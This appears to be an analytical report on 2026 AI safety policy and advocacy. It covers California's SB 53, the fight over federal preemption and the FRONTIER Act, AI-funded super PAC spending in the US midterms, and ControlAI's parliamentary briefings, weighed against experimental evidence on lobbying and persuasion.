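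Michael Dickens, by contrast, concluded from a brief look at history that weak regulation more often than not leads to stronger regulation. Frontier AI laws have mostly fit that pattern so far. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 a "critical first step" and credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. They see its main purpose as producing evidence for later laws, though it has produced little public evidence so far. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Proposing an amendment is easier for a company than campaigning for a new law, so having a weak law already in place may have made this request more likely.

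The Hugging Face attack complicates the argument because it might have prompted stronger rules even without SB 53. Illinois is better evidence for Dickens, since Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) already listed an Illinois frontier safety law on 4 June, five weeks before the attack. Colorado is evidence against him because in May 2026 it replaced its AI Act with a weaker law that relies on notices to consumers.

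A politician can also use a weak law to excuse a veto. When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's office answered that he had since signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated". He proposed updating it within three months.

Brundage and Dickens disagree less than it seems. Brundage wants states to build on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and his main complaint is that 2025 was wasted. If campaigners had refused to compromise, they would probably have got nothing from Newsom in 2025, so a weak law was likely the best available. Whether it was good enough depends on the deadline. California took 23 months to impose its first modest duties, and stronger ones will take at least three years from the first bill. Anyone who expects the deadline in 2027 has reason to find that too slow, but a 2035 deadline would leave time for several rounds of amendments.

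The cost of winning these laws is hard to determine. California requires organisations that lobby to report their lobbying spending every quarter. The reports list the bills an organisation worked on but do not divide the spending among them. A donor can therefore work out the most that a group like Encode could have spent on lobbying for SB 53, but not the actual amount.

### The industry's case against fifty sets of rules

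Technology companies object that state laws may conflict and that complying with all of them is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of the $600 billion, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that the CCIA's chief economist expects because companies would adopt AI faster. This part depends on the CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and no independent body produced the estimate. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. The CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in 2025. States enacted 131 of them, and only a few of those dealt with frontier safety. The $600 billion figure is therefore almost no help in estimating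 the cost of SB 53.

The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example at the December debate that Keith reported. Some laws require websites to verify users' ages, while other rules limit the personal data they can use to do so. The conflict is real, but it concerns online safety rather than frontier AI. Schruers also worries about the burden on small businesses, which the frontier laws mostly spare. In California, a start-up that trained a very large model would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but the heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

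Frontier developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents in California and 72 hours in New York, but they can satisfy both states by reporting within 72 hours. Differences in audit rules may cause more trouble. If California licenses one set of auditors and Illinois requires another, a company may have to pay twice for much the same work while auditors are in short supply. Schruers has a good argument for a common standard on audits, though that standard need not be weak.

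### Attempts to override the states

The main threat to these laws is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year House Republicans tried and failed to add a ban to the annual defence bill, as Semafor's *Debatable* reports. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress to oppose it.

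President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with federal rules.

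An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made this point as firmly as Democrats did. By late November 2026, no court had ruled against a state AI law as a result of the task force's work or the commission's theory.

States may still weaken their AI laws under pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the original law, so the lawsuits may have caused the rewrite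 or only sped it up.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress can override state laws, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most important current attempt to do so. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the frontier safety part of a 269-page draft they had published on 4 June.

The federal proposal is stronger than SB 53 in several ways. The June draft would have required large developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects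 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

In return, states would lose the power to go further. The June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI. The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States would keep their consumer protection laws and their rules on how people use AI.

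Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this turns "the current floor" into "a federal ceiling". Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, who plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill, said that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Another weakness of the June draft was that its audit and transparency rules would also have expired after three years unless a later Congress renewed them.

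On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the bar with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, also wants Congress to build on the strongest state protections, and the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis has called for a national minimum that states may exceed. The change would remove the greatest threat to SB 53 and its successors, and guarantee their survival where they are more protective than federal law.

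The wording could still cause disputes. Suppose federal law required reports of many kinds of incident within 15 days, and a state required reports of fewer kinds within two days. A court would have to decide which law protects people better. Schruers's objection would also remain, because companies would still face different rules in different states.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan had published only a summary of her new version, and Obernolte had not agreed to it. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Trahan would then have to reintroduce hers in the next Congress, where the Democratic majorities will probably like it better, but Trump could still veto it.

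Americans for Responsible Innovation launched advertisements in Massachusetts around the time of the June draft, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Seven weeks later she introduced a bill that still contained such a ban. She changed her position only after the Hugging Face attack and the November elections, so the advertisements deserve at most a small share of the credit.

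## Spending on the 2026 US elections

Two networks of AI donors spent more than $100 million on the elections that took place before Trahan changed position. Public First wants stricter rules for AI, and Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Both work mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them. This spending could affect AI policy by changing who wins, by frightening or reassuring legislators already in office, or by making voters care more about AI.

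### Where the money came from

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) does not list OpenAI itself among the donors.

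Public First followed a few months later, to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs it with the Republican Chris Stewart. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, passes money to three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for candidates of either party. Unlike the super PACs, the nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objects that this hides who is really paying for the advertisements.

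Anthropic is the exception because it announced its own donations, which total $40 million. Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use any of this money to influence an election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that many people had assumed the first $20 million would pay for campaign advertisements. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because money for educating the public frees other donors' money for campaigns. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money.

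| | Public First | Leading the Future | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | NDTV Profit |
| Primary record by early July | Won 10 of 11 races | 25 of 28 candidates won, with two still to vote | CNBC |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | About $15 million for him | More than $8.1 million against him | Stan |

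The totals are uncertain. The $63 million is Public First's own figure. The two networks' totals add up to $117 million, but a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which Stan cites, shows that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on House and Senate races. The larger sum may also include general advertising and state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds. On either count, the AI networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections.

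### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of the time, and Public First's won 59 percent. These rates are weak evidence of which network spent its money better, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A network that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each had a 50 percent chance could expect 42 wins out of 48 even if its money had no effect.

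Public First spent about $3.7 million per candidate, more than three times as much as Leading the Future, and put nearly a quarter of its money into one difficult race. One would expect a lower win rate from this approach, but it could still be the better one, because spending brings a return only to the extent that it raises a candidate's chance of winning.

A safe seat can still be a sensible target before the party has chosen its candidate. In March, Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republicans in House primaries. All three won, "all but guaranteeing" them a place in Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The network spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought money had more effect there, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch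 article.

But some of these candidates were already strong. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that President Trump had endorsed two of the three Republicans in the super PAC network's next round of spending. One of them, Aaron Flint, ran in a Montana district that Fox News called reliably Republican. He won the primary but lost in November.

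### What experiments say about persuasion

Researchers can test whether campaigning changes votes by contacting some voters at random and comparing them with voters they didn't contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 such field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate was that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet or a visit rarely changes that.

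Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Campaigns persuaded some voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to identify voters who might care. Contact long before election day also had an immediate effect, but that effect faded before the vote. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose.

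Most of the 49 experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, so they provide less evidence about television, which super PACs use heavily. In the best-known television experiment, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly assigned about $2 million of television and radio advertising across Texas during the 2006 governor's race (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). The television ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect soon disappeared.

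This evidence supports both networks' decision to concentrate on primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He attributes the retreat from those races to the industry's unpopularity, but the experimental results might have led to the same choice.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June would decide it. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. It attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded.

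Super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million on Bores's side, including money from outside Public First, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. With most votes counted, Bores had 35 percent and Micah Lasher had 39 percent.

Bores had started well behind. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman and Governor Kathy Hochul, who both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

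Bores's odds on the betting market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote. Some commentators conclude that the attack helped him, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noted early on that becoming the industry's first enemy had raised his profile. But Lasher's odds also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, as other candidates faded.

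The polls don't show whether the spending helped Bores either. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that each network circulated a favorable poll in March. Public First's poll had Bores leading with 20 percent, while Leading the Future's had him at 11 percent. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, and the polls in May put the gap at four points or less. The narrowing could reflect a modest effect from the late spending on his behalf, or ordinary movement in a race with a lot of press coverage.

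If the $19 million caused all of Bores's 21-point rise on Kalshi, each point cost about $900,000. The true cost was probably higher, because free publicity must have caused some of the rise. The value of a point depends on how much more Bores would have done in Congress than Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. After winning, Lasher pledged to pursue much the same AI regulation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores knew the subject better and might have led on it, so electing him instead of Lasher would have made some difference, but much less than electing a supporter of regulation instead of an opponent.

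Leading the Future won but lost support from two donors. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested strongly, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

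Public First has a better claim to have influenced other races. It spent over $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission and narrowly won her primary in North Carolina. The experiments suggest that money can matter in a race like this. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law, also won seats with the network's help, though nobody has shown that either needed it.

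### South Carolina

The Leading the Future network spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election, and its candidate lost. Darline Graham, a Republican, took over her brother Lindsey Graham's seat after his death in July. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million to help her keep it. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews by about four points, in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

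Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and Carson concluded that support for data centres "can't help you". Local reporters gave other reasons for Andrews's win. In the WFAE interview *Annie Andrews' surprise Senate win shakes up SC politics* (2026), Maayan Schechter credited a well-funded campaign about the economy and rural hospitals in a very good year for Democrats. *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years* (Wilson and Adcox, 2026) describes a feud among Republicans, some of whom resented Trump's choice of Graham and urged people to write in another name.

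The AI money was also only part of the outside help. The main Republican Senate super PAC invested $5 million in October and Trump's own super PAC added $827,000, according to CBS News' *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). Graham might have lost by more without the outside money, so her defeat doesn't prove that it had no effect, but $4.8 million was not enough to save a weak candidate from a national swing.

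### The national swing and the exit polls

Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the new Congress, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. That change would be far larger than anything the AI networks could have achieved in individual races, and its causes had little to do with AI. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll, only 38 percent of voters approved of Trump, and the economy was the most important issue. The network's analysts called the election a referendum on the president.

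AI was still more prominent than in any previous US election. In June, the research firm Blue Rose found that it ranked 29th of 39 issues for voters, although its importance had risen faster than any other issue's. In November, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good.

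In the CBS poll, calling an issue a "major" factor does not mean that it decided a person's vote, since about nine in ten voters said this of the cost of living and about as many said it of government corruption. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but voted for Republican candidates anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

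Data centres are also a different issue from catastrophic risk. Someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about water or electricity prices and have no opinion on whether an outside auditor should examine a frontier model. Politicians can satisfy such voters with a local building ban that doesn't make the models safer.

The super PACs are partly responsible for AI's new prominence. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed in June that the industry's spending had made the technology more visible to voters. News coverage of the spending probably contributed more than the advertisements, since those attacking Bores were largely about Palantir. Data centre construction and the year's hacking incidents would have raised the issue anyway. To the extent that Leading the Future made AI more prominent, it worked against its aims, because most voters who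 noticed AI disliked it.

### What legislators may have learned

Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, the tech industry association that opposed SB 53, told Rogelberg that the networks were partly trying to signal to other politicians. He said Leading the Future wanted politicians to think they would lose their seats if they regulated AI without the industry's input, while Public First wanted to show that it would defend them.

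The model for this spending was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and Congress later passed a law on stablecoins that the industry wanted. If Brown's defeat frightened other legislators, the spending affected far more than one seat. But the threat did not last, and Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026 after making data centres a central theme of his campaign.

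An industry super PAC may have a harder time with AI than with cryptocurrency, which few voters had strong feelings about. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending, according to a syndicated story on NDTV Profit. Even winners whom Leading the Future helped have distanced themselves from it. Donalds backed state AI rules, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the super PAC's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

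Donations can still get donors meetings with officials. In another experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the attendees were campaign donors, senior officials took part three to four times as often. Those donors had given directly to campaigns, which super PACs cannot do, and getting a meeting does not guarantee a vote. But a meeting may be enough for a network that only wants to weaken or delay a bill.

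Blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto with every member voting would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Saurav Ghosh of the nonpartisan Campaign Legal Center expects the industry's money to pay off in the new Congress, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The first votes on AI bills in 2027 will test his prediction.

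### A company that funds its own regulation

The main ethical objection to Public First is that Anthropic would benefit from the rules it pays others to promote. Anthropic already has a safety framework and outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a rival with neither. Lasher treated the two networks alike in his victory speech, promising not to take his cues from either of "the two big AI companies". Leading the Future used the support Bores received from rival super PACs against him, so the money may have lost him some votes.

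When Anthropic announced its first donation, it wrote that AI companies have a responsibility to make the technology serve the public good and not only their own interests. A self-interested company would say the same. The frontier laws offer a better reply to the suspicion of self-interest, because they put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and largely spare start-ups. Voters and legislators can also judge a bill on its merits, whoever paid for the campaign.

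The secrecy is harder to excuse. The network demands transparency from AI companies but hides most of its own funding, which leaves it open to the charge of hypocrisy. Carson told CNBC that the donors include employees of OpenAI and Google, who may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Kovacevich also thinks Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. He speaks for an industry that opposed some of those laws, but an arms race in political spending is a real danger. More than $27 million went into the Bores primary, where both candidates favoured regulation, and some of that spending cancelled out.

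The Republicans Public First backed did worse in November than the Democrats it backed, and several lost. If AI safety comes to look like a Democratic cause, it will be harder to win the Republican votes that a federal law needs. A donor who wants such a law in 2027 may now gain more from a persuadable Republican senator than from another Democrat in a safe seat.

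## Briefing lawmakers and persuading the public

Briefing sitting lawmakers usually costs much less than trying to change who gets elected, and it can start at any time. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, has spent about two years explaining the risk of human extinction to members of the British Parliament, usually one at a time.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and wrote to members who had never heard of it. When a politician agreed to meet, two staff members usually attended, explained the danger from AI and asked the politician to sign a public statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak in debates or propose legislation. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes this as a bet on common knowledge, because politicians find it easier to take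 a position once they see colleagues take it.

She gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them to politicians in person. About 42 percent were for members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35 percent for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. MPs and staffers who saw an early version of the statement warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 politicians had signed by February. The first few supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues.

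*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, is the most detailed assessment. It counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most 78 signatures, so at least a third of the signatories probably joined another way. This fits García Martínez's account of support spreading between colleagues.

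The statement is milder than ControlAI's own position, and a politician can sign it without supporting a ban. Signatories repeat other people's warnings about extinction, call superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

### How fast, and at what cost

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. Three of them show how much the result depends on what one counts:

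| Campaign | Supporters | Time | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Signed a statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a motion for a climate law |

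ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour. But lgonza counts from December 2024, while García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's rate to 75 a year, which is still fast. The comparison with the People's Pledge is less favorable to ControlAI, because only about 46 of its signatories were MPs. However, the other campaigns began with an issue that politicians already knew, whereas very few legislators anywhere had spoken publicly about extinction from AI.

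The assessment is not independent. lgonza and a co-writer disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and includes some of its staff, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. They conclude that further funding would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk, but they compared only how quickly politicians signed up.

The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) calls the budget small but gives no sum. About three advisers worked on the British campaign for 16 months, or four working years in total. If a working year costs £100,000 with overheads, which is a guess, the total was £400,000, or £3,200 per signature. Including ControlAI's whole staff of 9 to 15 people would multiply that by three to five, though many of them worked on publicity or on other countries. Even the highest estimate per signature is a tiny fraction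 of the $3.7 million that Public First spent per candidate, but a signature is worth far less than a vote in Congress.

### Whether British policy moved

Some signatories also acted in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, co-sponsored by eleven MPs from three parties, would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

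On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill covers any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can displace or get round the authorities. A developer might not know that a system fits this definition until after building it, so the bill's effect would depend largely on its other main provision, which lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors" to superintelligence.

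Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers. The government refused to back the ban. It was still considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

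Then the official position began to change. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) still described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator that could pause dangerous training or block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

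On 30 November Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what he wants other countries to agree on, including prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. He promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The announcement does not mention a ban or a bill on frontier AI.

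ControlAI may have contributed to this. It had briefed the prime minister's office, and the September letter had asked for an international effort through the G20. But Burnham gave other reasons. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he read MPs a warning AISI had sent him that weekend. He also said AI had enabled a recent cyberattack on the government's welfare department, and praised his AI minister for improving everyone's understanding of the subject. He had just received AISI's warning and was about to chair the G20, so he might well have chosen AI without any campaign.

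ControlAI also spoke mainly to people who do not write government policy. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. More than two years after the first briefing, Britain had no new binding rule for frontier developers. The campaign has made it easier for a future government to find votes for such a rule, but its benefit still depends on somebody proposing one.

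ControlAI is now trying the same method elsewhere. In Canada, one staff member briefed about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the US, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices with little more than one full-time position.

### Two outcomes in Washington

The Center for AI Policy's mission was to convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation, according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. He appealed for donations when the centre had 30 days of money left, after the kind of donor that usually funded it had turned it down. The centre closed in 2025 for lack of funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

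Some of the centre's problems were internal, including hiring mistakes. Its supporters also blame donors who prefer research to advocacy and expect more proof from advocates. Donors can read a research paper, but a lobbyist may work on a bill for a year and have nothing to show for it until the bill passes. US tax rules also favour gifts to research charities over gifts to lobbying groups. ControlAI's list of signatories partly solves the problem of proof, because it grows every month and anyone can count the names. But donors who pay for signatures may get more of them without making a law any more likely.

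Unlike the signatories of the 2026 employee letter, the centre had a finished proposal. In its last normal week, its staff finished estimating what its model law would cost the government and companies, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77*. Green-Lowe warned that closing would damage relationships with congressional offices and make it harder for later advocates to gain influence. Staff who leave take their contacts with them, so an interruption in funding can waste earlier work. That is a risk in this field because donors often decide from year to year.

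Little more than a year later, Congress had become far more interested. In November 2026, House members formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to look into AI failures and help write AI bills. It can also draw on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services. A caucus cannot pass or block legislation by itself, but this one may be useful after the next incident, because some members will already know whom to call and what to propose.

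Beyer also helped write one of three serious frontier AI bills circulating by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

It is impossible to say how much of this advocates in Washington achieved, because the Hugging Face attack and the election results would have drawn attention to AI anyway. But members of Congress who wanted to act needed someone to explain the subject. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who found in December 2024 that at least five congressional offices did not know that existing whistleblower laws leave out AI developers' staff.

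### What experiments say about lobbying

A few political scientists have tested lobbying by choosing at random which legislators to contact. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan worked with advocacy groups whose supporters emailed randomly chosen members of the New Hampshire legislature about a bill on smoke-free workplaces. He compared the votes of members who were emailed with the votes of those who weren't, and found that the emails had a substantial effect. Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar test in Michigan, where constituents phoned legislators about an anti-bullying bill. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), they estimate that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

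By contrast, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found no effect in any of the four field experiments they ran in two state legislatures for *The Limits of Lobbying*.

One possible explanation is that a voter's email gives a legislator information about the next election, which an interest group's own arguments do not. The type of legislature may matter too. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, who earn $100 a year and have almost no staff, so a burst of emails probably stands out more than it would in a professional legislature. Chance is also a serious possibility, because most state legislatures have fewer than 200 members, and an experiment that small can easily miss a modest effect or exaggerate one.

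Given these results, we can't assume that ControlAI's signatures will turn into votes. Politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation, and signing a statement is easier than voting against one's party. But few MPs had a fixed opinion on superintelligence, so a briefing could change their minds more easily than it could on a familiar subject.

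ControlAI could test at little expense whether its briefings change what legislators do. It plans to work in every G7 country and cannot brief everyone at once, so it could choose at random which legislators to approach first. After six months, it could compare how often those legislators and the ones not yet approached had spoken or voted on AI. Legislators in the first group would talk to those in the second, which would make the measured effect too small, but even a rough result would be better evidence than a list of signatures.

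### Messages to the public

Campaigners also hope that voters will put pressure on politicians. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested how warnings of catastrophe affect people's concerns about AI. In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants much more throughout.

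This is useful to campaigners because some critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased decisions. But a survey answer given soon after someone reads a headline is weak evidence of what that person will think a month later. In the Texas experiment on election advertising, strong effects on voters' preferences soon disappeared, and the effect of a single headline is unlikely to last longer.

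Experts may be harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their reactions to safety arguments. Reading safety texts shifted their opinions only slightly, and the results were inconclusive. Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about basic AI safety ideas. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so this finding doesn't show that learning more would make experts more worried. The small shifts suggest that a short text, at least, does not close the gap in concern between experts.

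Most of the public may already be persuaded. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and only 2 percent think AI is advancing too slowly, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Another advertisement to persuade people that AI is dangerous adds little when most already think so. Getting them to act on that opinion would help more.

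Videos are a popular way to reach the public. In *How Cost Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compare channels by viewing time per dollar, adjusted for who is watching and how well the video conveys the message. For example, a hypothetical $100,000 video that a million people watch for five minutes each would get 50 viewer-minutes per dollar before those adjustments. The measure doesn't show whether viewers changed their minds, acted on the message, or would otherwise have watched a similar video.

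ControlAI's figures suggest that emails from the public rarely win a politician's signature. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced between five and ten signatures, or at most one per 1,000 emails. If one in 1,000 of the imaginary video's million viewers sent an email, the resulting 1,000 emails would produce at most one signature, for $100,000. Meetings produced a signature about half the time. The emails probably helped in other ways, since García Martínez says they made MPs more aware of the issue, but they look like a supplement to the briefings and a poor replacement for them.

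### The fear that advocacy backfires

Besides encouraging people to build AI, which Dickens thinks past advocacy did, a campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan cause.

AI has not yet become a very partisan issue. Wiblin reports that Democratic and Republican voters feel much the same about AI, and almost 80 percent of Republicans want to keep the safety rules. García Martínez expected British parties to react differently to her briefings but found that a politician's background mattered more than their party. ControlAI has good reason to keep its support spread across parties. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison, relied on a single party, and its group of MPs shrank from more than 130 to 49 after the 2024 election.

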